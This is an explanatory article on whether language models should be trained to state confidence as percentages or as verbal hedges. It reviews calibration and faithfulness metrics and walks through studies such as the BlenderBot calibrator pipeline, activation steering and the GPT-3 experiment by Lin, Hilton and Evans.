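# Percentages or Hedges: Which Format to Train Language Models to Use When They State Confidence

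## Two ways for a model to state its confidence

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get some answers wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on how models express doubt, describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify the source of news excerpts. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

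One remedy is for the model to state in its output text how sure it is, which researchers call verbalized confidence. The model can give a number, such as "70%", or a hedge, which is a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is, such as "possibly", "very likely" or "I'm not sure, but". A developer can ask for either form in the prompt or train the model to produce it unasked. Training requires choosing a format, because somebody has to write the confidence into the training examples.

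### One answer written twice

A model asked "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" might answer 1869, and some method of estimating its confidence might give 0.7. That number is the confidence label, which the model will learn to reproduce. In the numeric format, the training answer is "1869. Confidence: 70%." In the verbal format, it is "It is likely that the Suez Canal opened in 1869." Both examples have the same question, answer and label, and a clean comparison would vary only the format.

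The verbal version also requires deciding which hedge stands for 0.7. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, trained Google's Gemini models with a phrase table, a list that pairs each hedge with a probability or a range. In their table "likely" begins at 0.75, so an answer with a label of 0.7 would get "probably" instead.

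There are several ways to obtain the label. Chaudhry and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true" as the label. Other researchers ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs, or they use the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning further trains an already trained model on example inputs and desired outputs. It adjusts the model's weights so that each token of the desired output becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss as the negative sum of the log probabilities of the desired output's tokens.

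That loss doesn't measure whether the answer is right or how close the model's number is to the label. If the label is 70%, two models that give "70" the same probability incur the same loss, even if one favors "69" and the other favors "10". The loss also treats "likely" and "probably" as unrelated words. With either format, good calibration after training therefore depends heavily on good labels.

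Labels can also become wrong as the model's knowledge changes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a training set is fixed, whereas the correct label depends on what the model knows at the time. An example that pairs "I don't know" with a fact the model knows teaches it to express doubt without cause, as would one that labels the same fact "10%".

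### Scoring the statements

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration can't be judged from a single answer, so the table below uses six invented ones. The last two columns convert each percentage into a hedge, using Chaudhry and colleagues' table, and then convert the hedge back into a number. That number is the middle of the hedge's range, which is how Chaudhry and colleagues score hedges.

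| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Hedge | Middle of the hedge's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | right | highly likely | 0.93 |
| B | 90% | right | highly likely | 0.93 |
| C | 70% | right | probably | 0.685 |
| D | 70% | right | probably | 0.685 |
| E | 70% | wrong | probably | 0.685 |
| F | 30% | wrong | unlikely | 0.285 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

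$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

For the six percentages, this gives (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.49 + 0.09) / 6 = 0.13. Answer E, which was wrong but given 70% confidence, accounts for well over half of the total.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. With $B_m$ for the answers in group $m$:

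$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Both answers given at 90% confidence are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Two of the three answers at 70% are right, which makes the gap about 0.03. The one answer at 30% is wrong, so the gap is 0.30. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level, is 0.10.

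AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For example, four right and two wrong answers make eight pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in six pairs and ties in the other two, the AUROC is (6 + 1)/8, or 0.875. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

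A model can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. If the model had given all six answers the same two-thirds confidence, its ECE would be a perfect 0, since four of the six are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair would tie, and its Brier score would worsen to 0.22. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that always states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help tell good answers from bad.

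When the hedges in the table are scored, the Brier score is still 0.13 after rounding, and the AUROC is still 0.875 because the order of the answers has not changed. The ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but only because of where the midpoints of the ranges happen to lie; the model has not improved. A small difference in ECE between a model that gives percentages and one that hedges could have the same cause. A phrase table can also change AUROC when it puts different confidences under one hedge; for example, 0.65 and 0.73 both become "probably".

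AUROC matters most when somebody has to decide which answers to withhold. It mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions in the published results that Yona and colleagues reviewed in 2026. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a quarter of its answers wrong. To bring the errors down to 5%, it also had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them. They conjecture that models lack the information to separate truth from error much better than this. If they are right, changing the format in which models state their confidence will not give them that information.

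### Matching the facts or matching the model

Calibration compares a confidence statement with how often the answers are right. Another check compares the statement with the model's own behaviour. If a model answers 1869 on one try and 1871 on the next, answering "1869" with no sign of doubt hides that variation, whichever year is correct.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this idea into a score. Faithfulness is agreement between how sure an answer sounds and how consistently the model gives that answer when sampled repeatedly. How sure it sounds is its decisiveness, a number from 0 to 1: the probability that a reader would give the claim on the wording alone. For consistency they drew 20 further answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the first. For an answer with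 several claims, faithfulness is

$$1 - \text{the average over claims of } |\text{decisiveness} - \text{consistency}|$$

Suppose that 14 of the 20 further answers agree on 1869, so consistency is 0.7. If a reader takes "It is likely that the canal opened in 1869" to mean 0.75, the answer scores 0.95. The same answer with no hedge has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.70.

A model that is consistently wrong can be faithful but poorly calibrated. If it wrongly answers 1859 all 20 times, an unhedged "1859" is completely faithful but counts against its calibration. Yona and colleagues (2026) call such cases "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. They favour faithfulness as a goal because it depends only on the model's internal state, which training can in principle reach. That is a fair argument about feasibility, but faithfulness does little to help a reader who needs the correct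 date.

Yona and colleagues compared models by averaging faithfulness evenly across levels of consistency. On this scale, perfect agreement scores 1 and a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. The GPT and Gemini models of 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. Prompts that asked for hedges raised the best of them, Gemini Ultra, to 0.70 on one set of questions. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the same scale.

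Researchers can test either format for accuracy or consistency. They can check "I am 90% sure" against repeated samples, and Chaudhry and colleagues scored hedges for calibration. But if one team trains percentages to match accuracy and another trains hedges to match consistency, we can't tell whether the format or the goal caused the difference in their results.

### The opening case for each format

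Percentages are easy to score because a program can extract "70%" from an answer and put it into the formulas above. A user can also set a cut-off, such as checking everything below 80%. Hedges must first be converted to numbers because they are not directly comparable across answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to convert them: using values that people have assigned to particular hedges, learning a mapping from a small calibration set, or using a second language model to interpret the hedge in context. Each method can add errors.

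A percentage may be less precise than it looks. People treat multiples of five as round numbers and often hear 65% as an approximation. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence also clusters on a few round values. Ulmer and colleagues worry that users will think a number is better grounded than it is, particularly where nobody could compute the true probability.

Chaudhry and colleagues give four reasons for using hedges: people find them more intuitive than raw numbers, they fit naturally into an answer, they can indicate where the doubt comes from, and they suit conversion to speech. The last reason is weak, since a speech synthesizer can read "seventy percent" aloud. Experiments with users are needed to test the first. Fitting naturally into an answer is an advantage in longer responses. A response can state that Barack Obama is an American politician and add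 "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", so that the doubt applies only to the birth year. A single percentage at the end would not show which claim is uncertain.

The strongest of the four advantages of hedges is that they can name the source of doubt. A user who reads "It depends on what you meant" knows to rephrase the question, and one who reads "I do not recall" knows to look the answer up, but "70%" could mean either kind of doubt. A model learns to name the source only from examples that do so. The phrase table that Chaudhry and colleagues used runs from "impossible" to "certain", and its hedges differ in strength but give no reason for the doubt, so training on it does not teach this skill.

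People disagree widely about what probability a given hedge conveys, which is a serious defect if the user has to act on it. Ulmer and colleagues reply that vague wording may be more honest when the probability is itself uncertain. People also hedge for social reasons unrelated to probability. A speaker who is quite sure can say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" just to be polite, and language models learn from text full of such sentences.

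### What researchers have used so far

Ulmer and colleagues collected 53 papers on verbalized confidence, the earliest they could find being from 2022. Of the methods, 61% use numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 or up to 100. Only 19% have the model work a hedge naturally into its answer. Other verbal methods limit the model to a single hedge or a fixed scale of phrases. The survey attributes the preference for numbers largely to the ease of extracting and evaluating them.

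In 78% of this work, researchers prompted the model for its confidence without training it; 14% used supervised fine-tuning, and a few recent papers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Even fewer papers fine-tune models and cover both formats. One example is the 2022 GPT-3 experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans.

The heavy reliance on prompting is a problem because a prompted model's stated confidence shifts with things unrelated to the answer. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models 250 trivia questions while varying the role the model played. In a neutral setting, most models used one format or none. When they played a citizen speaking to a monarch, they almost always expressed confidence, often in both words and numbers. Calibration varied drastically across roles, although the questions were identical. Across all the tests, calibration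 error reached 44% for numbers, and the use of hedges ranged from perfect to reversed, with confident wording on the wrong answers.

The text that models learn from may be part of the cause. Across news, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers, how often people used each hedge correlated moderately with how often the models used it (a rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.53). The correlation was weaker for percentages (0.06 to 0.47). Ulmer and colleagues could not confirm that the models had trained on those texts, so this evidence is only suggestive. It fits the warning in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning on confidence labels is an attempt to replace that style with confidence based on measurements.

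## BlenderBot and the control of expressed doubt in dialogue

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, built the first full system for adjusting how much doubt a chatbot expresses. The final version of the paper appeared in a journal in 2022. They used BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, pretrained on Reddit discussions and fine-tuned for engaging small talk. BlenderBot is very weak by today's standards, but the system's design is still in use. One component estimates whether an answer is right, and another chooses the wording to match.

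### A chatbot that was usually wrong

The questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with lists of acceptable answers. BlenderBot answered without documents or search results and got 4.8% of the test questions right. Mielke and colleagues had picked the version that people found most engaging, not the one with the most factual knowledge. Each reply had to be at least 20 tokens long, so BlenderBot could never just say "I don't know".

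Human annotators sorted BlenderBot's replies into three levels of confidence: admitting it didn't know, answering with doubt ("I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles"), and answering confidently. They put replies that ignored the question in a separate off-topic class. BlenderBot answered 29% of the test questions confidently, and only about 14% of those answers were right.

Training required tens of thousands of labeled replies, too many to annotate by hand. A program labeled correctness by checking whether the reply contained an acceptable answer. Mielke and colleagues labeled confidence with a classifier they had trained on 2,000 annotated replies. The classifier separated confident replies from the rest with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.97, but it was poor at telling the two lower levels apart. It labeled as "unsure" about two-thirds of the replies that people had marked as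 admitting ignorance.

### From a probability to a hedge

BlenderBot first answers the question as usual. A small neural network called the calibrator then takes the vectors that BlenderBot computed while processing the question and the reply, and outputs the probability that the reply is right. Mielke and colleagues trained the calibrator on 50,000 questions and BlenderBot's replies to them.

In the second step, the pipeline converts the probability into a control token, a marker in the input that the model has learned to associate with some property of its output. It picks the "confident" token if the probability is above 0.375 and the "unsure" token if it is below. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) had already used such tokens to set a chatbot's style.

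Finally, a fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot receives the question, the original reply and the token, and rewrites the reply to express the level of confidence the token indicates. For example, the original bot described frogmouths as a type of amphisbaenian, a legless reptile, living in freshwater. The full pipeline answered, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." A frogmouth is a bird, so the doubt was justified, but the rewrite replaced one wrong answer with another.

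The calibrator had an ECE of 0.018, but always saying 5% would also have scored close to zero. The average negative log of the probability given to the actual outcome is more informative, and lower is better. The calibrator scored 0.165 on this measure, while always predicting 4.8% would score about 0.193. So the calibrator had learned a little about which answers were right.

The calibrator may have largely learned which questions are hard. A version given only the question did almost as well (0.180), as did a separate language model given the text but not BlenderBot's internal vectors (0.164). BlenderBot did badly on questions beginning with "who" and "which", and a calibrator can learn that pattern without information about which facts the bot has stored.

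### Why the generator needed two training stages

In the first stage, Mielke and colleagues took 25,000 TriviaQA questions and added a token to each for the confidence level of BlenderBot's reply. They discarded the wrong and off-topic replies and trained the model to produce the remaining ones from the question and the token. The trained model hedged or sounded confident on demand, but it wrote a new answer each time. With the "confident" token, it kept only 56.81% of the answers that the original bot got right.

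Training the second-stage model required examples of the same answer expressed at two levels of confidence. No such dataset existed, so Mielke and colleagues generated the examples with the first-stage model. They gave the second-stage model the question, the original reply, a confidence token and a second token reading "same" or "different", and trained it to produce the first-stage model's reply at that confidence level. They used "same" when both replies were right and "different" when only one was. They discarded pairs in which both were wrong, because there are too many ways to be wrong for the label to mean anything. When the model is used, the second token is always "same".

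After this stage, 88.46% of the right answers stayed right when the model rewrote them with the "confident" token. Annotators judged 96% of the replies written with that token to be confident, and about 99% of those written with either of the other tokens not to be. The 88.46% figure doesn't cover wrong answers, which the training did not teach the model to preserve. This may explain the frogmouth example.

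Tone and content were also not fully independent. When every reply had to sound confident, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 7.7%, probably because BlenderBot's doubtful replies often didn't answer the question, while a confident reply has to give an answer, which is sometimes right. For example, when asked how many Von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, BlenderBot replied that it was "not sure" and made a false remark about a novel instead of giving a number.

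### What the system gained and lost

Mielke and colleagues tested the full pipeline on 3,793 questions. The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. Overall accuracy rose from 4.8% to 5.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The counts below come from their confusion matrix and these percentages. Those marked "about" are estimates.

| Replies | Original BlenderBot | With calibrator and control tokens |
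|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1,062 | 72 |
| Confident and right | about 145 | about 28 |
| Confident and wrong | about 917 | about 44 |
| Not confident, or off-topic | 2,731 | 3,721 |
| Not confident or off-topic, but right | about 37 | about 165 |

The pipeline reduced the number of confident errors by about 870 and the number of confident correct answers by about 117. That is worthwhile if confident errors do real harm. But only 2% of the bot's replies now sounded confident, and about 85% of its correct answers came with a hedge or an admission of ignorance, so a user who accepted only confident answers would miss them.

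Some of the rise to 38.9% in the accuracy of confident replies came from hedging nearly everything. When Mielke and colleagues used the "unsure" token for every reply, without the calibrator, about 27 replies (0.7%) still sounded confident, and 22.2% of those were right. That percentage is rough because it rests on so few replies. The calibrator accounts for the rest of the rise.

### What three levels can express

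In practice the system used two levels. Mielke and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that made confident answers most accurate, and the search set the lower threshold to 0, so the pipeline never used the "don't know" token. This doesn't show that the level is useless, because moving a reply from "unsure" to "don't know" barely affects the accuracy of confident replies, which is what the search maximized.

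People also found the levels hard to tell apart. All three annotators agreed on the level of confidence in only 43.6% of cases, although at least two agreed in 97.6%. In 94% of cases, all three agreed on whether the answer was right. Many replies took the form "I don't know, but I know that...", which fits both lower levels, and the 20-token minimum encouraged them. The low agreement is therefore partly due to this particular bot, and annotators might agree more often about a system with shorter replies.

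A larger problem is that the wording of each level doesn't match how often its replies were right. Replies in the confident class were right 39% of the time, and the others about 4% of the time. The order is correct, but few people would take a flat assertion to mean 39%, or "I'm not sure, but I think" to mean 4%. A phrase table could match the hedges to the probabilities, but BlenderBot would then have asserted almost nothing. The calibrator gave only 28 of the nearly 5,000 test answers a probability above one half, and the highest was 0.78.

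The system could have printed the number that the calibrator produced. A percentage would have distinguished an answer with a 30% chance of being right from one with a 2% chance, whereas the token marked both as "unsure". Mielke and colleagues did not test percentages, so we can't conclude from their experiment which format is better. The experiment does show how much information a format with few levels discards, even when the estimate is good.

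### Changing the estimate or the wording alone

Keeping the calibrator and the generator separate lets a developer change one without retraining the other. Mielke and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could admit ignorance where mistakes are sensitive, express doubt deliberately to give the other person room to answer, and guess confidently in casual chat where a silly mistake does no harm. The same generator can follow all three policies. A model trained to hedge without a separate calibrator can't switch between them unless its training adds a way to do so.

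Researchers can also test which component is at fault. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed with perfect knowledge of the errors with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. Perfectly placed hedges cut people's acceptance of wrong statements from 59% to 34% and did not significantly affect their acceptance of right ones. When hedges were based on the model's own estimate, acceptance of the errors it failed to flag rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. If that rise is real, a missing hedge can make an error more convincing once people expect hedges.

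In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a modern version of the pipeline that doesn't require fine-tuning the answering model. It estimates confidence, corrects the estimate with a curve fitted to questions with known answers, looks up hedges of matching strength, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. The lookup replaces BlenderBot's three tokens with a much finer-grained set of phrases.

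Yeh and colleagues tried several ways of estimating confidence with the same rewriter. The best was to sample 20 answers and measure how much they agreed in meaning. This cut the calibration error of the final wording by 45% to 59% on three question sets, averaged over five open models. The pipeline beat prompting a model to hedge. It also beat a version that gave the rewriter the corrected estimate but no list of hedges, which suggests that a language model doesn't reliably turn a probability into words on its own. Three small language models served as the readers in this evaluation, so the gains may not carry over fully to people.

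### Steering doubt inside the model

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, changed how much doubt a model expressed by altering its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, rather than by using a control token. They averaged the activations for questions the model answered with much doubt, then subtracted the average for questions it answered with little. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations made its answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound more sure. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on two other sets of questions.

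Here too the estimate is separate from the wording. Ji and colleagues sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning and computed how spread out the groups were; they called this semantic uncertainty. Verbal uncertainty is how much doubt the wording conveys, or one minus decisiveness, as judged by another language model. For a question $x$ that their detector flagged as likely to produce a false answer, they changed the activation $h$ along the direction $r$:

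$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(x)\,r, \qquad \alpha(x) = \text{clip}\bigl(\text{semantic}(x) - \text{verbal}(x),\ 0,\ \alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

The strength $\alpha$ is thus how much more doubt the model should express than it does. Because $\alpha$ can't fall below 0, the method can add doubt but can't remove a needless hedge.

Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average. The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over three question sets. The column for hedged wrong answers is all wrong answers minus confident wrong answers after steering.

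| Model | Confident and wrong | Wrong but hedged, after | Refused | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Hedging accounts for only part of the improvement. In the smaller Llama, confident errors fell by 10.1 points, of which 3.4 became hedged errors and 6.7 became refusals. Refusals also replaced 2.1 points of right answers. Steering towards doubt often made the model say "I don't know" instead of "I'm not sure, but".

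Random directions also cut the smaller Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA, from 23.3% to 20.1%. The real direction cut them to 19.0%, so most of the gain there may come from disturbing the model in any direction. On the other two datasets, confident errors were much lower with the real direction than with random ones, at 26.2% against 35.2% on one and 21.6% against 28.8% on the other.

The same approach works for percentages. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found one direction that tracks how often a model answers a question correctly and another that tracks the confidence it states. The two were nearly at right angles, so the stated number reflected little of the accuracy information. Miao and Ungar used a linear predictor to estimate accuracy from the first direction, then steered along the second until the stated confidence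 matched the estimate. On math problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B. These figures use the average of 50 steered confidence statements per question, so a user who saw only one would get a noisier number.

Larger models may do some of this separation themselves. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B, mainly with a prompt that asked for a verbal confidence class. They copied activations from just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence dropped, although the second question and answer had not changed. This suggests that the model forms an estimate around the time it finishes the answer and puts it into words later. If so, training on either format could teach the model to report an estimate that already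 exists.

### Making the claim less specific

A model can also express doubt by making a less specific claim. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, give the example of a model that wrongly ranks Los Angeles as the largest US city. It could answer "possibly Los Angeles" or "a coastal city". The second answer is true and needs no hedge.

The method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones to form increasingly large sets. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the answers inside it and excludes those outside. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the system first gave Kiev, then a major center "in central or eastern Ukraine", and then a major center of Ukraine, which was the only correct answer of the three.

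The remaining choice is how large the set should be. Jiang and colleagues test different sizes on questions with known answers and keep those for which they can statistically reject an error rate above a chosen ceiling $\epsilon$. The guarantee has the form

$$P(\text{error rate} \le \epsilon) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the calibration questions were misleading. It holds for new questions of the same kind, not for any question a user might ask. It covers the error rate over many answers and can't say how likely one particular answer is to be right.

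By giving vaguer answers, Llama 3 8B was right more often than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions on which GPT-4o scores 38.2%. This isn't evidence that Llama knows more, because vague claims are easier to get right. Vague answers also give the user less information. If a model says "a coastal city" instead of "possibly Los Angeles", the user can't check its best guess or tell that it was unsure.

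Sampling 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 of the rewritten claims. The instruction specified one of four levels of confidence, from "guess" to "certain", much as BlenderBot's control tokens specified a tone. On claims from biographies, rewrites at higher levels were more accurate, whereas the same model without the fine-tuning did not follow the levels consistently.

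*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) extended the idea to long answers, where the doubt may concern a single date. The method splits an answer into separate claims and asks the model for a numeric confidence in each. If a claim falls below a threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and scores those too. The method keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does, and then reassembles the text.

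To measure how much information this loses, Goren and colleagues counted the entities that fit each claim. If $n$ of the $N$ people in a database fit a claim, its information is $1 - \log n / \log N$. Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, 20,313 of them born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39, while "born in England" scores 0.28. They then plotted the error rate against the share of information kept. For biographies, the area under that curve was on average 21% smaller than when they deleted doubtful claims, and 36% smaller for GPT-5.2.

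This system uses the model's stated percentages to choose the wording, but the reader sees neither a percentage nor a hedge. Goren and colleagues also tried token probabilities and the probability the model assigns to its claim being true, but the stated percentages gave the best trade-off. Human and model judges generally preferred the rewritten answers, though how strongly depended on which model had written them.

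## GPT-3 trained on percentages and on five confidence labels

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans made the first side-by-side comparison of the two formats in training. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) to state its confidence as a whole percentage and another to state it with one of five words. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the design is still useful because both versions used the same questions, answers and confidence labels.

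### How the two training sets differed

The questions came from CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of computer-generated arithmetic task. Lin and colleagues divided the tasks into sub-tasks by the number of digits and by how the numbers were written, such as "1000" or "1,000". GPT-3 first answered every question, and its answers then stayed fixed, so the scores depended only on the confidence attached to them.

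Each question's confidence label was GPT-3's accuracy on the whole sub-task. This is a crude measure, since GPT-3's errors on most two-digit multiplications could give even an easy product such as 10 × 10 a low label. Lin and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of about a hundred addition and subtraction sub-tasks, which gave roughly 10,000 training examples.

For example, GPT-3 correctly answered that 7 less than 58 is 51, and the label for that sub-task was 44%. In the percentage format, the training target was "44%". For the word format, Lin and colleagues divided the scale into five equal intervals and assigned a word to each, so the target was the word for 40% to 60%. To score the words, they converted each to the midpoint of its interval (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%).

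Lin and colleagues stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when more training no longer improved the Brier score on the training questions. They then tested the model on two other groups of tasks. The "Multiply-divide" tasks were harder than the training tasks. The "Multi-answer" tasks had many right answers ("Name any prime number smaller than 100?") and were much easier, with GPT-3's median accuracy at 65%, compared with 21% on the training tasks. To be calibrated on them, the model had to state much higher confidence than was usual in its training examples. They also repeated the experiment with Multiply-divide as the training group.

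### Four comparisons

The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, where lower is better. The last column is a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, the value that scored best on the training group.

| Trained on | Tested on | Percentages | Five words | Same confidence for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Multi-answer | 22.0 | 29.0 | 34.1 |
| Add-subtract | Multiply-divide | 15.5 | 12.7 | 15.3 |
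| Multiply-divide | Add-subtract | 17.0 | 16.4 | 20.1 |
| Multiply-divide | Multi-answer | 36.3 | 30.5 | 40.1 |

The words did better than the percentages in three of the four comparisons. This is easy to miss because Lin and colleagues reported only the percentage scores in their main results table and put the word scores in an appendix. They wrote that the two formats perform similarly, citing as evidence that both tended to score badly on the same sub-tasks of Multiply-divide. Two formats can share weak sub-tasks even if one is better overall, as the words were on that test.

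A table in the main text compares the fine-tuned model, labeled only "verbalized probability", with simpler predictors. The scores it gives for the fine-tuned model, 29.0 and 12.7, come from the five-word version. That version beat a linear classifier trained on GPT-3's embeddings (vectors that represent the text) on both tests. The percentage version would have done worse than the classifier on Multiply-divide, scoring 15.5 to the classifier's 14.0 (lower is better).

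The four results don't clearly favor words. The scores average 22.7 for percentages and 22.2 for words, and Lin and colleagues gave no error ranges. On Multi-answer, percentages won by 7.0 points after training on Add-subtract but lost by 5.8 after training on Multiply-divide. Three of the four Multi-answer scores are worse than 25, the score a model would get by always saying 50%.

Changing the training group worsened the Multi-answer score by 14.3 points for the percentage version but only 1.5 points for the five-word version. This may be because, as Lin and colleagues observed, the fine-tuned model seemed to state a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in training. GPT-3 was rarely right more than half the time on Multiply-divide sub-tasks, so a model trained on them saw few high percentages.

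With five words, all the sub-tasks between 80% and 100% provide examples of the same word. If 2,700 examples were spread evenly, each of the five words would appear 540 times and each of the 101 possible percentages about 27 times. This difference could explain why words did better after training on Multiply-divide, but Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation. It also doesn't explain why percentages did better on Multi-answer after training on Add-subtract.

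### The five words were people's names

The five confidence labels used for these scores were "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". Lin and colleagues also tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", but found that the names worked very slightly better and used them throughout. Some of the paper's illustrations show "Medium" as the model's output, so readers can easily assume the scores are for ordinary confidence words.

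The experiment compares percentages with five unordered labels and does not test hedges. GPT-3 had read words like "probably" many times before fine-tuning, and the associations it had formed might help or hinder it in learning to hedge well. A label like "Matt" has no such associations with confidence. Users also can't interpret the label without a key, so the results don't show whether people understand words better than numbers.

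The results do show that a model can learn to express confidence with labels that didn't previously have that meaning. Fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to sort its answers into five classes, and any five distinct tokens might have worked as labels. The percentage version had to learn up to 101 classes, although GPT-3 already had some information about their order from ordinary text. The two versions thus differed both in the number of levels and in whether the labels had a familiar order. Lin and colleagues also tried five labels ordered from "lowest" to "highest", and adding the order made very little difference. The number of levels is therefore the likelier cause of the gaps, but this was a side test that they described in one sentence.

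In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned models on five equal confidence intervals, and they took the same view of wording, calling the choice of text for each interval arbitrary. They used phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence" only so that people could read them. They derived the labels by sampling 100 answers per question and correcting the results using questions with known answers.

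Models fine-tuned to state their confidence in five phrases separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original models did when prompted for their confidence. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, AUROC was 0.743 for the fine-tuned Llama 3B against 0.548 for the prompted original, and 0.693 against 0.587 for Ministral 8B. Accuracy fell after fine-tuning, from 61% to 53% for Llama and from 64% to 60% for Ministral. Hager and colleagues did not train a version on percentages, so the AUROC gains could come entirely from the labels.

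### What rounding to five levels costs

Five levels are coarser than 101, which should put the names at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage can be calculated. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states the confidence $m$. The outcome is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-m)^2 + (1-p)m^2 = p(1-p) + (m-p)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ remains even if the model states exactly $p$. The term $(m-p)^2$ is the error added by stating a different number. If $p$ is 0.44 and the model has to round it to 0.5, this term is 0.0036, or 0.36 on the scale of the table above.

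To find the average cost, suppose that the true probabilities are spread evenly over an interval of width $w$ and that the model always states the middle. With $u$ for the distance from the middle, the average is

$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2}u^2\,du = \frac{w^2}{12}$$

For five intervals, $w$ is 0.2, and rounding worsens the expected score by 0.0033 on average, or 0.33 on the table's scale. The effect is largest at the edge of an interval, where it reaches 1 point. Many of GPT-3's answers may have been near an edge, because its accuracy on many sub-tasks was close to 0 and the lowest name stood for 10%. Even so, 1 point is far less than the three largest gaps in the table (2.8, 5.8 and 7.0). Rounding calibrated confidence also can't improve the expected score, yet the names scored better in three comparisons.

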